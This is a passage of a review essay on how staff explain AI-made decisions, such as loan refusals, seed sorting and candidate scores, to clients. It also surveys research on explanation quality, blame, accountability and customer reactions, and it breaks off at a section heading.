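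The managers also used the sorters' explanations to answer buyers' complaints. A manager could call a sorter for evidence that the seed was good, and sometimes the company concluded that the buyer had mishandled the seed and refused a refund. Much like the bank's customer, the buyer faces a company that has both the machine and the person who interprets it. Mayer and colleagues interviewed sorters and managers but no buyers, so their study cannot show whether buyers found these explanations convincing or fair.

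### Recruiters who redesigned the report

The consumer goods firm has over 200,000 employees, and another of the researchers did fieldwork in its human resources department between October 2018 and April 2022. The number of people interviewed is unclear, because the study's text reports 46 interviews and informal conversations, while its data overview lists 35 recruiters and 21 senior managers, 56 people in total. Some conversations may have included more than one person, but Mayer and colleagues do not explain the difference.

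The recruiters selected candidates for job interviews with senior managers and briefed the managers on them for ten minutes beforehand. The recruiters used to base their choices on résumés, test scores and motivation letters. Senior managers thought their own business experience was a better guide to who would succeed, and complained that weak candidates were wasting their time. This was a serious problem for the recruiters because their performance appraisals took into account how many of their candidates passed the interview.

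In mid-2018 the firm introduced an AI tool that predicted a candidate's suitability from patterns linking personality traits to employees' performance. Recruiters saw the predictions on a dashboard and clicked a button to filter out candidates who missed a preset threshold. They no longer had access to résumés or letters. For the candidates who got through, the tool produced personality scores, graphs and a word cloud of traits. One recruiter had no idea whether the word cloud showed a candidate's strongest or weakest traits.

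The recruiters put this output on their slides anyway. Mayer and colleagues call this *showcasing*, which means presenting the system's output prominently and keeping one's own judgement out of it. One recruiter told managers that a candidate had a very good AI score and that the word cloud showed she was assertive but modest. Managers had never thought much of the recruiters' judgement, so the recruiters lost little by leaving it out, and they found that managers dismissed a score less readily than an opinion.

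Managers were impressed by the scores at first, but during 2019 they began to ask what the numbers meant. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad and, when told it was low, asked why. Another knew that 1,192 was a good score and 984 was not so good, but had no context for either.

At the end of 2019 the recruiters began a four-month project with the tool's developers to redesign the output. The system now automatically generated a new report for each candidate, with a written description beside every score and a plot of the candidate's traits against those of high- and low-performing employees. The report highlighted unusually strong or weak traits and suggested interview questions about them. In the study's terms this is *calibrating*, or redesigning the system's output so that it appears to explain itself.

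The report contained much of the recruiters' judgement, since they had written the descriptions and chosen which employees served as benchmarks. A different comparison group could have made the same candidate look weak on a different trait, just as it can change the reasons given for a loan refusal. Managers had readily challenged the recruiters' opinions, but they were unlikely to challenge a benchmark if they did not know that a recruiter had picked it.

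Managers liked the new report and used it to ask candidates about their low scores. One manager doubted a candidate's motivation but wanted to hire her, partly because her AI score was the highest. The recruiters took this reliance on the scores as a sign of success, but it also made the interview a weaker check on the system. If a high score persuades managers to pass a candidate, the recruiters' pass rate will rise whether or not the tool picks good employees. Mayer and colleagues do not report pass rates or how the people hired performed in the job.

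They do warn that calibrating may weaken the recruiters in the long run, because managers cannot appreciate a contribution they don't see. The fieldwork ended too early to show whether this happened. One recruiter dreamed of letting "the tool speak for itself", but a firm that achieved this might well question whether it needed a recruiter at the briefing.

### Respect and repeated contact

Mayer and colleagues use two conditions to explain why their three cases differed. How staff first respond to the system depends on whether clients regard their expertise as unique. Clients of the loan officers and seed sorters did, so these staff saw the system as a threat and masked its output. The recruiters, whose clients did not, saw the system as an opportunity and showcased it.

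Whether the explanation then improves depends on repeated contact, because returning clients can say what was missing. Respect still affects how it improves. The sorters added their own expertise to the explanation, while the recruiters made theirs even less visible.

| | Repeated contact | One-off contact |
|---|---|---|
| **Clients regard the expertise as unique** | Seed sorters: masking, then enhancing | Loan officers: masking, with no change |
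| **Clients question the expertise** | Recruiters: showcasing, then calibrating | No case observed |

Under the model, staff in the empty cell would showcase the output and never get better at explaining it. An example might be a call-centre worker telling a stranger about a refused credit card.

With only three cases, it is hard to isolate the effect of each condition. The loan officers were the only group with one-off contact, but they also differed from the seed sorters in other ways that could have kept them masking. They had a page of bullet points and a supplier that kept its rules secret, whereas the sorters could compare the machine's images with actual seeds all day. Mayer and colleagues write that the sorters changed partly because of their daily work with the system, not only because of pressure from managers, but their model leaves this daily work out. Repeated contact probably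 helps much more when staff have something to study between complaints.

The clients who came back also had power over the staff. A supply chain manager could raise a bad explanation in a team meeting, and a senior manager's opinion of a candidate affected a recruiter's appraisal. Bank customers have no such power over loan officers, so even a customer who visited the branch every month might still hear the same vague remarks about income thresholds.

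The decisions were about seeds and job applicants, not these clients. Applicants care about the outcome, but the recruiters' task was to tell managers why the system had chosen someone, and the study does not describe anyone explaining a rejection to an applicant. It is surely easier to convince a colleague who wants to hire somebody than a customer who has just lost the chance to buy a car. The recruitment case is therefore weak evidence that loan officers would learn to explain refusals well just by seeing their customers more often.

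The researchers noticed the pattern while discussing their separate field studies, and they built their model from the same cases it explains. This is a reasonable way to develop a model, but it still needs to be tested on other cases. One test would be to compare how officers at a single bank explain refusals to long-standing customers and to new ones. Both groups are members of the public refused by the same system, so a difference in the explanations would be better evidence that contact matters.

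### Whether anyone finds out that the decision was wrong

Mayer and colleagues consider an explanation successful if clients understand and accept the decision and staff keep their authority. This standard makes sense in a study of authority, but clients can accept a false explanation. Masking met the standard as long as the supply chain managers accepted explanations about colour.

A seed company can find out fairly easily whether its machine was right. One sorter sometimes disagreed with the machine's choices, then heard from buyers that the seed was good, and concluded that the model did the job much better. An employer can watch how the people it hires perform, but this takes longer, and it can't see how the applicants it filtered out would have done. A bank has the same problem with the customers it refuses.

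Buyers report only on the seed the company sells, so the company would never learn from them that the machine was discarding good seed. But it could check by planting a sample of the rejects, which is much cheaper than lending to a sample of refused applicants.

The sorters therefore got two kinds of feedback, which the model does not separate. Managers told them whether an explanation was useful, and buyers' experience showed whether the seed was good. The recruiters' feedback, as the study describes it, was almost entirely about usefulness. This may partly explain why the sorters learned to interpret their system while the recruiters mainly learned to present theirs better.

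Some broader evidence suggests that the second kind of feedback matters. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies to see whether people working with AI did better than the better of the two alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did clearly worse, by about 0.3 standard deviations. When they got both, it tended to do better by about the same amount, although the uncertainty range included zero.

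Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants this feedback, and none compared people who got it with people who did not, so other differences between the studies could explain the result, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. The participants also had some say in the final answer, unlike a loan officer or a seed sorter. Still, people plausibly learn more from an explanation if they can check the AI's decision against what happened.

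### Learning the wrong lesson from an explanation

Earlier experiments show what can happen without such a check. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 people played a game in which they decided whether to lend each of a series of borrowers 10 units of money. A player who lent the money ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so lending was better on average than keeping the money if the chance of repayment was above one half. The borrowers were real people who had made their repayment decisions in an earlier study.

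Players saw ten facts about each borrower, including how patient, competitive and agreeable the person was. They made ten decisions alone, 20 with an AI prediction and then ten more alone. About half of the players also saw coloured bars, calculated with LIME, showing how much each trait had contributed to the prediction. Nobody found out between rounds whether the borrowers had repaid.

The bars changed how players judged borrowers even after the AI was gone. Players gave competitiveness about 2.5 times as much weight as they had at the start, and patience about 1.6 times as much. The bars had marked these two traits as especially important, which players had already tended to believe. Predictions without bars had no lasting effect on how players weighed the traits.

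Players were less willing to give up a belief. At the start they relied most on agreeableness, which, according to the bars, had almost no influence on the prediction. They gave it less weight while the bars were on the screen, then went back to relying on it.

Overall, the explanations made players worse at lending. Those who saw them made the more profitable choice 60.7% of the time before the AI appeared and 56.5% of the time afterwards. Players who saw only predictions went from 60.3% to 62.7%. Most of the harm during the AI rounds came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, players who saw explanations refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only predictions.

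The bars correctly showed that competitiveness counted against these borrowers. But the model still predicted repayment after weighing it against the other factors, while many players treated one bad factor as decisive. In the same way, a loan officer who keeps seeing irregular income on lists of reasons could come to regard every freelancer as a bad risk, and might steer some away from applying.

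Trust in the system seems to make people more open to learning from it. In the working-paper version of *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) found that the lasting changes occurred mainly among players who guessed that the AI was right at least 75% of the time. It was correct for 69.8% of the borrowers, so the players who learned the most from it probably overrated it.

Explanations influenced experts too. In the 2023 paper's second experiment, 153 property professionals estimated the price per square metre of apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. Those who saw SHAP values for the city, the balcony and the district's share of Green voters later changed their estimates of what each feature was worth by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who saw only the AI's predictions. An explanation had about 50% more influence if it agreed with what the professional already believed,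 and this bias was strongest when the professional was confident.

The new beliefs also affected price estimates in another market. Bauer and colleagues asked the participants to price an apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. The explanations had linked a low share of Green voters to lower prices in the two western cities. For a Chemnitz district with few Green voters, professionals who had seen the explanations estimated €3,140 per square metre on average, while those who had seen only predictions estimated €5,141.

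This shows that people carry such lessons elsewhere, but not that doing so leaves them worse off, because the estimates for Chemnitz were not significantly less accurate. A seed sorter could likewise learn what a pattern means in tomatoes and assume it means the same in peppers. Field trials like the sorters' small research projects would help catch such mistakes.

### How well people understand what they have learned

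More recent experiments suggest that it is hard to tell who has understood a system. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people a task somewhat like the seed sorters'. They saw line graphs with highlighted sections, which indicated what a simulated AI had used to put each graph in one of two classes. They practised on 20 graphs, finding out the AI's decision each time, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more.

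The researchers varied how accurately the highlighting covered the right section. Participants predicted less well with 70% or 55% overlap than with complete overlap, and the result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some did much better than guessing. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct.

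A seed sorter could likewise predict what the machine will do, feel sure of the reason and satisfy the managers, yet be wrong about what the model responds to. Field trials can expose a false belief about the seed but may not expose one about the model. Sorters may well do better than people in a short experiment because they have far more practice, but Mayer and colleagues did not test sorters.

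The listener's reaction is also an unreliable test. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. Among people with no experience of AI, text explanations persuaded 76.7% to switch when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience were more discerning, with rates of 51.1% and 36.9%. A bank that judged its officers' explanations by how many customers accepted them would learn very little about whether the explanations were true.

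There is also little evidence that explanations give people lasting skill. An earlier study of image classification, *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), found that explanations improved people's performance while the AI was helping but had no notable long-term benefit. They also tended to make people copy the AI's mistakes. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying architectural styles on their own afterwards. An officer who gets a faulty explanation from a bank's system may therefore repeat the error to later customers, including those for whom the system's explanation is accurate.

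The form of the explanation may make a difference. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that give a single value with those that give an interval. For a loan, the first kind might give an income of €45,000 and the second a range of €45,000 to €60,000. Compared with no explanation, only the intervals significantly improved both how well people understood the model and how much trust they showed in it. The senior managers who could not interpret a score of 59 were asking for something similar, because they wanted to see how it compared with other scores.

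*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains why a single value can mislead, using a loan model based on age, income and account balance. A customer who hears that an income of €45,000 would have been enough will assume that €50,000 would be too, but with a complicated model this can be false. The customer would have drawn a sensible conclusion from the loan officer's correct statement. If the customer then gets a better-paid job, reapplies and is turned down, the officer will not find out if the two never speak again.

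## Who is blamed, and when staff shift the blame

A loan officer who delivers a wrong refusal may take the blame or pass it on. Workers seem to expect both to happen with AI. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) reports on workshops where managers and workers discussed AI agents that could stand in for a manager. One worker imagined following an agent's advice and having it backfire: "I'm probably the one who takes the fall." Another worried that the agents would become a convenient excuse, because having one "gives people something to blame".

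### One refused loan, two outcomes

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the first of these fears after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology at the operator's expense. Memex's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car.

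A pilot or safety driver at least has controls, even if the automation makes them hard to use well. A loan officer who may not override the system has no control over its decision, so it makes even less sense to blame the officer. But a crash usually leads to an investigation, which may uncover a fault in the design, while a wrongly refused loan leads at most to a complaint about the officer.

The opposite outcome is that nobody answers for the decision. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the analyst Dan Davies calls an arrangement that produces this outcome an *accountability sink*. Both rule books and computer systems can have this effect. An accountability sink also cuts off feedback, because people harmed by a decision cannot reach anyone who can change it.

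Suppose a bank refuses a customer a car loan because its records list one of the customer's debts twice. The customer complains that the loan officer was evasive. The branch manager decides the officer should have spotted the duplicate, reprimands the officer and apologises to the customer. The officer is now the crumple zone who takes the blame, and nobody investigates how the debt got into the records twice.

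Suppose the officer tells the customer that the system decided. The branch manager adds that branches cannot change credit decisions. The credit department says the model passed its tests, and the supplier says the model worked correctly on the data it received. The company that sold the data says it doesn't make lending decisions. All of these statements may be true, but the customer still has no one to complain to.

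In both versions, the debt is still recorded twice, and either can easily lead to the other. An officer reprimanded for one refusal has good reason to blame the system next time. A customer who has tried four departments may come back and shout at the only person they have met.

An officer who says "the system decided" shifts blame to the machine only if the officer made the mistake, in this case by typing the debt in twice. If the duplicate came from outside, the officer was stating a fact. Researchers who counted every such remark as blame-shifting would misjudge many honest officers.

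### Thinking before a decision and defending it afterwards

Making people answerable does not always make them more careful. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this. They found that people think harder and look for flaws in their own reasoning mainly when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did, and those who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it.

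People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or for how it turned out (*outcome accountability*). Lerner and Tetlock found that process accountability is more likely to encourage careful thought. Someone judged only on results may stick with a failing choice in the hope of proving it right.

A loan officer who is handed a finished decision is in a poor position on nearly all these counts. The loan has already been refused when the officer learns of it, so justifying the refusal carefully cannot improve the decision. The customer usually knows little about credit models, and the officer can easily tell what the customer wants to hear.

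However, the theory fits imperfectly because it describes people defending their own decisions, and an officer may feel no commitment to a machine's refusal. How the officer responds probably depends on whether the customer thinks the officer made the decision. Officers who let customers believe this, including those who mask the system's output to protect themselves, will probably defend the refusal as if it were their own. If they have said openly that the system decided, they can instead tell the customer what the customer wants to hear, that the refusal looks unfair. Officers can respond in either way without finding out whether the refusal was right.

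Officers still make some choices before the system decides, such as whether to check a debt that looks odd. The research suggests they will check the figures more carefully if they know a colleague will later ask how they did it. A bonus for lending volume makes them answer for an outcome instead. At the European bank that let staff rescore applications, that incentive encouraged officers to keep changing the figures until a loan passed.

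### Sharing responsibility with an AI system

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people hold an employee more responsible for a team's mistake when the employee works with an AI system than when the employee works with a colleague. In four online experiments, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with one or the other. The bank later found that the team had made a mistake, and nothing in the story indicated which of the two had caused it. Participants rated the employee's share of the responsibility from 0 to 100, where 100 meant all of it. Some imagined being the employee, while others judged somebody else.

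| Mistake | Employee in the story | Responsibility when paired with AI | Responsibility when paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Participant | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified client finances | Somebody else | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | Somebody else | 65 | 54 |
| Loans customers couldn't afford | Participant | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeat) | Participant | 56 | 45 |
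| Discriminatory lending (repeat) | Somebody else | 64 | 55 |

The consistency is impressive, especially since people usually try to avoid blame. But the effect is relative, because participants in the first experiment still gave the AI system slightly more responsibility than they took themselves. Their answers also varied much more when the partner was an AI, so the averages combine people with very different opinions. With a human colleague, many may have picked a number near the middle because an even split seemed fair.

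Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human responsible because they see the AI system as less free to act. In the experiment on falsified finances and wrong file numbers, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. How much of a mind participants attributed to the AI system did not explain the effect, and neither did a feeling that AI threatened their own worth.

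If this explanation is right, the result should weaken or even reverse for a loan officer who cannot change the decision. The employees in these stories belonged to teams that could approve loans and set the amounts. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing cases where procedures constrain the human. But a constraint can reduce blame only if people know about it. An officer who hides the system from a customer appears to have decided freely, so hiding it may attract the blame it was meant to avoid.

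People also seem able to blame a machine without expecting it to put things right. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two surveys of 200 people each, using real bail cases from Florida. Participants blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same decisions, whether they advised or made the decision. But they gave humans much more responsibility for the job itself, such as protecting the defendant's rights. They wanted both AI systems and humans to justify their decisions.

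By analogy, a customer who is refused a loan could blame the system and still expect the loan officer to sort out the problem. One banker Lee and colleagues interviewed described having to help refused customers "figure out what to do next". The analogy is limited because bail and lending differ, and the survey participants were judging strangers' cases.

### Whether an explanation moves the blame

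Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations could make it harder to hold people responsible for what an AI system does, although supporters of explainable AI often argue the opposite. We blame people partly for acting on bad reasons. A system that lists reasons may seem to act on them, and so draw blame away from the company that built it.

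The paper also raises the concern that an explanation can give the impression that the people affected by a decision controlled the result. For example, a customer who hears that paying off €3,000 of debt would have secured the loan may seem to have only themselves to blame, even if the model weighed the debt badly. The officer who passes on this explanation then shifts responsibility to the customer, perhaps without meaning to.

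*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) later tested the concern about blaming the machine in three experiments with 1,153 people. Adding a simple explanation did not change how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. But when the explanation was plainly discriminatory, for instance because it cited race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, though they did not blame the system more.

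Blame for developers depended largely on how fair the decision seemed, and blame for users more on how harmful it seemed. Fairness and harm had little effect on blame for the machine, which depended mainly on whether participants thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who thought so blamed it as much as they blamed the people involved.

These results suggest that simple explanations do not turn the machine into a scapegoat, though longer or more humanlike ones might. Lima and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people blamed users less when machines explained their mistakes. In lending, the "user" could be the bank, which deploys the system, or the officer whom the customer sees typing into it. The experiments do not show which of them a refused customer would blame, or whether it matters that the officer reads out the explanation.

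The 2023 results suggest that lenders have an incentive to explain decisions vaguely. When a clear explanation exposes discrimination, people blame those behind the system. A phrase such as "unstable financial situation" gives the customer much less to object to, so a bank worried about blame may prefer it.

### Officers who would rather not know

People who fear blame can also avoid finding out whether there is anything to blame them for. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied this with people acting as loan officers for a real American lender. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, Chan recruited 2,512 participants online and showed them pairs of unemployed borrowers, each asking for $10,000. An AI system put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the system and fund only the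 safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

One group got a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while the other could earn a dollar if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it.

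The repayment bonus made people more eager to see the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference was clearest when they knew the explanation might involve race and gender, and it almost vanished when Chan replaced these with arbitrary details. The plan in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) used whether a phone number was odd or even as the arbitrary detail. This is good evidence that people were avoiding what the explanation might reveal rather than the effort of reading it.

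When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. This gave those with the repayment bonus more reason to worry about losing it.

Choosing not to know did little to protect loan officers from penalties when other people knew about that choice. The plan let participants reduce a loan officer's bonus by paying one cent for each dollar they took away. Altiorem reports that they took an average of 13.3% of earnings from officers with the repayment bonus who had accepted biased recommendations. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part.

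A bank officer who cannot override a refusal has less reason to avoid the explanation than one who can, because the officer could not approve the loan even after learning that the refusal was biased. But not knowing about the bias still spares the officer from deciding whether to report it, what to tell the customer and whether to keep delivering such refusals.

Pay may also have the opposite effect in a bank branch. Chan's participants earned more if a loan was repaid, whereas many real officers earn more if the bank makes a loan. An officer paid by volume has a financial reason to read the explanation for a refusal closely. If the system shows no reasons, the officer cannot be accused of choosing to ignore them. If observers judge chosen ignorance harshly, they should direct more of that judgement at the bank that decided to withhold the reasons.

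People may also neglect explanations when they have nothing to hide. In another of Chan's experiments, the AI system had labelled a borrower high risk, and participants had to predict whether the borrower had repaid. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and participants could pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then found out that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

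This news made the explanation more useful, because participants now knew to discount the label if the gap was behind it. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the logic. A loan officer who knows that a customer's balance swings because of large invoices could make the same mistake and never ask whether the swings caused the refusal.

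### Calling the system an employee

Some companies now give their AI systems names and list them as staff, which may make the systems easier to blame. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a draft study from Boston University and Boston Consulting Group, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or its work. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass reports that one manager's company had an agent called Kevin. When something went wrong, people there would ask why Kevin had made a mistake.

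The researchers then ran an experiment, with 813 managers in the final analysis. Each had 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that the drafts were produced with an AI tool, others that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and others that they came from a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same for everyone. Afterwards, each manager divided accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

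Across all managers, calling the system an employee had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | about 27% |
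| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for an additional review | 50% | about 72% |

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* overstates the shifts in accountability by presenting them as results for managers in general. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to this subgroup, only about 60 of them were assigned each label. Their firms also tended to be larger and were more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues tested size, industry and AI use as explanations, but none reproduced the pattern. Still, the researchers assigned the labels at random but not the charts, so something else about these firms may have made the label matter.

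Managers who made the extra requests for review may have been shifting work to others, but they also recognised that somebody needed to do it. Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, described the requests as "passing the buck" in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). But the experiment paid managers for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and charged them if they had not needed one. Managers who checked ALEX-3's work were less accurate, so some were surely right to ask.

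Wiles and colleagues draw on Lerner and Tetlock's review to explain the drop in care. Managers who use a tool expect to answer for the result, so they check it, while managers who supervise an employee can leave more of the responsibility with the employee. But an AI system cannot lose a bonus or a job. One manager recognised this and still concluded that an AI system's mistake was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

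That manager could have checked the work, so the remark excuses a failure to do so. A loan officer who said the same about a refusal would mostly be right. The drop in checking doesn't carry over to the officer either, since the officer has no decision to review. But the tendency to hold a named system responsible may carry over. If a bank gave its credit model a name and a job title, officers and customers might be more likely to blame the model for a mistake and forget who approved the model.

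### Blame-shifting by staff who cannot override

There is little direct evidence about staff who cannot change the decision, and it comes from interviews and observation. The clearest example of shifting blame is the newcomer at Main Finance who ended arguments by pointing to the screen. Masking can also shift blame, because an officer who cites the customer's credit history without knowing the real reason for the decision puts the responsibility on the customer. Nobody has measured how often officers shift blame in these ways.

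There is similarly little evidence that officers serve as crumple zones, taking the blame for the system's errors. Lee and colleagues quote no banker who was punished for a wrong refusal, and the German officers' fears for their jobs and reputations don't show that anyone blamed them. Lee and colleagues do cite research on frontline supervisors who are held accountable for results they can neither fully understand nor contest, but those supervisors manage other workers under an algorithm and do not explain refusals to customers.

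An experiment could fill much of this gap. Researchers could ask loan officers to explain the same refusal to a customer, and let only a random half of them override it. They would also need to vary whether the officer's typing error or something the officer had no part in caused the refusal. Otherwise, they could not tell an officer who was shifting blame from one who was telling the truth.

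## How customers react to a machine's decision delivered by a person

A loan officer who cannot change a refusal may still help the customer by explaining the reason, suggesting what to do next or listening. But the officer may also add nothing except the impression that a person has considered the case. Most experiments on customers' reactions measure whether people are satisfied, think the decision is fair or accept it, all of which are possible without understanding the decision.

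### A refusal from a person or from a machine

*Thumbs Up or Down*, by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, reports ten studies that compare decisions by algorithms and by people. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, the researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that either an algorithm or an employee had decided their application, such as one for a loan or a membership, and then asked what they thought of the company. Participants reacted less warmly to an approval from an algorithm than to one from an employee. The difference was smaller for refusals.

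Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, suggests in Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms?* that people find it easier to take an approval as a sign of their own merit when a person gave it. He also suggests that people who are refused protect their self-worth by blaming the decision-maker, whether human or machine. If he is right, a bank gains little goodwill by having a person make the refusals.

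Other experiments disagree on whether customers react worse to a refusal from a machine or from a person. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in FinTech decisions* (2023) reports two experiments with 503 customers of financial technology firms. Participants reacted better to a personal-loan refusal from an AI system than to one from a person, but reactions depended on the type of credit. Bortne (2024), in a conference poster, asked people to imagine a bank's reply to a mortgage application, signed by either a "mortgage robot" or a named adviser. They considered the robot's refusal far less suitable, even though the instructions said that they had knowingly asked for more than they could afford. An earlier review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), likewise found no consistent answer to whether people see human or automated decisions as fairer.

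None of these comparisons quite fits the loan officer, a person delivering a machine's decision. A customer who thinks the officer decided is in much the same position as the participants who heard from a human. If the customer knows that the system decided, their position is closer to that of the participants who heard from a machine, except that they have somebody to talk to.

### Advice from a banker who used AI

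In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) combined a person with a machine, though for investment advice rather than refusals. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict defaults. Twenty-seven bankers then assessed ten loans each, saw the network's risk ratings and made final recommendations. The bankers ended up disagreeing with the network on 30% of the loans and were about as accurate as it was.

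In autumn 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches, and the analysis covers 130 of them. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, then received advice and decided again. A lottery picked some customers to receive the real result of one decision. The researchers randomly varied the source of the advice:

- 45 customers got advice from the AI system alone.
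- 42 got advice from a banker who had worked with the AI system and had the final say.
- 43 got the same advice from the banker, but the researchers did not mention AI.

On the four loans where the banker and the AI system gave identical advice, customers followed it 79.2% of the time when it came from the banker working with AI and 68.3% when it came from AI alone. After adjusting for differences such as age and first choices, Yang and colleagues put the gap at 15.5 percentage points. Because the study had few customers, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 25 points. The effect was clear only for riskier loans.

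Customers followed the banker's advice about as often whether or not they knew about the AI. This is some reassurance for loan officers who fear losing respect if they admit to using a system. But the banker in this experiment had the final say, and admitting to having no say is more awkward. The customers also read the advice on a screen, so the experiment did not test what a banker's manner or patience would add.

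In an online follow-up with 87 people in the analysis, all participants received the same advice and were told it was right about 70% of the time. They followed it in 71% of cases when it came from a banker using AI and in 65% when it came from AI alone. They had expected the banker with AI to be more accurate, but this expectation didn't explain the difference. The difference seems to have arisen partly because people who were unsure of their own choices felt more secure and comfortable relying on a banker.

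The adjusted effect was only about 7 points online, compared with 15.5 in the branch experiment. The difference could be due to chance or to a flaw in that experiment's design. Branch customers who dealt with a banker had read that the banker's pay created no incentive to mislead them, while those advised by AI alone got no similar assurance.

### When the advice is wrong

If a banker persuades people by making them comfortable, that comfort could also lead them to accept a wrong decision. Yang and colleagues warn about this, but their experiment could not test it properly. The advice was identical on four loans, and it was right on all of them. The adjusted estimate effectively depends on those four loans too, because the statistical model gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline. The experiment therefore shows that a banker made good advice more persuasive, but not whether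 a banker would do the same for bad advice.

The result on earnings has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues report that customers advised by the banker with AI had payoffs 44.92% higher than those advised by AI alone, but following correct advice more often was bound to raise payoffs. The percentage is also easy to misread because it comes from a model of the logarithm of each payoff, which gives enormous weight to losing everything. The banker's involvement could produce the reported figure solely by preventing a total loss in eight more cases out of every 100.

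The advice looks less impressive when measured in euros, because the average payoff per loan across all three groups fell from about €115 before the advice to €111 afterwards. Both the banker and the AI system had warned against a loan that would have turned €100 into €231, and both had recommended one that defaulted. Under the paper's payoff formula, a customer who followed the banker's advice every time would have averaged about €111. Someone who hated losing money might still have preferred to follow it, since only one of the six loans the banker recommended defaulted.

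A persuasive loan officer can affect only what a refused borrower does next, because the borrower, unlike an investor, has no advice to follow or ignore. If the refusal is wrong, a borrower who leaves feeling reassured may never try another lender or ask the bank to check the data.

### Feeling informed about a refusal

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, tested how explanations affect people's opinion of a refusal. They showed 397 online participants the cases of people whose home-loan applications a model had refused. Participants rated whether they had received adequate information, which the researchers call *informational fairness*, and whether the decision process was trustworthy. Each group saw everything the previous group had seen, plus something more:

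| What participants saw | Informational fairness (1 to 5) | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the company had refused the loan | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| The facts the model had used | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| The order of importance of those facts | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Three changes that would have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 |

Listing the facts made no significant difference by itself, and it led many participants to ask why the model used gender at all. In an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, people similarly moved money away from banks whose loan algorithms used information that could reveal sex or ethnicity.

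These ratings show that people felt better informed, but Schoeffer and colleagues did not test whether those people understood the model. They also did not compare a good model with a bad one, which they say is needed to tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

The participants commented on whether an applicant could act on the suggested changes. One liked the suggestion of a different loan term because the applicant could change it immediately. Others called some suggestions barely achievable, or doubted that buying in a different area would make anyone more likely to repay. But the participants were judging strangers' applications, so nobody had to follow a suggestion.

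### Spotting a wrong refusal

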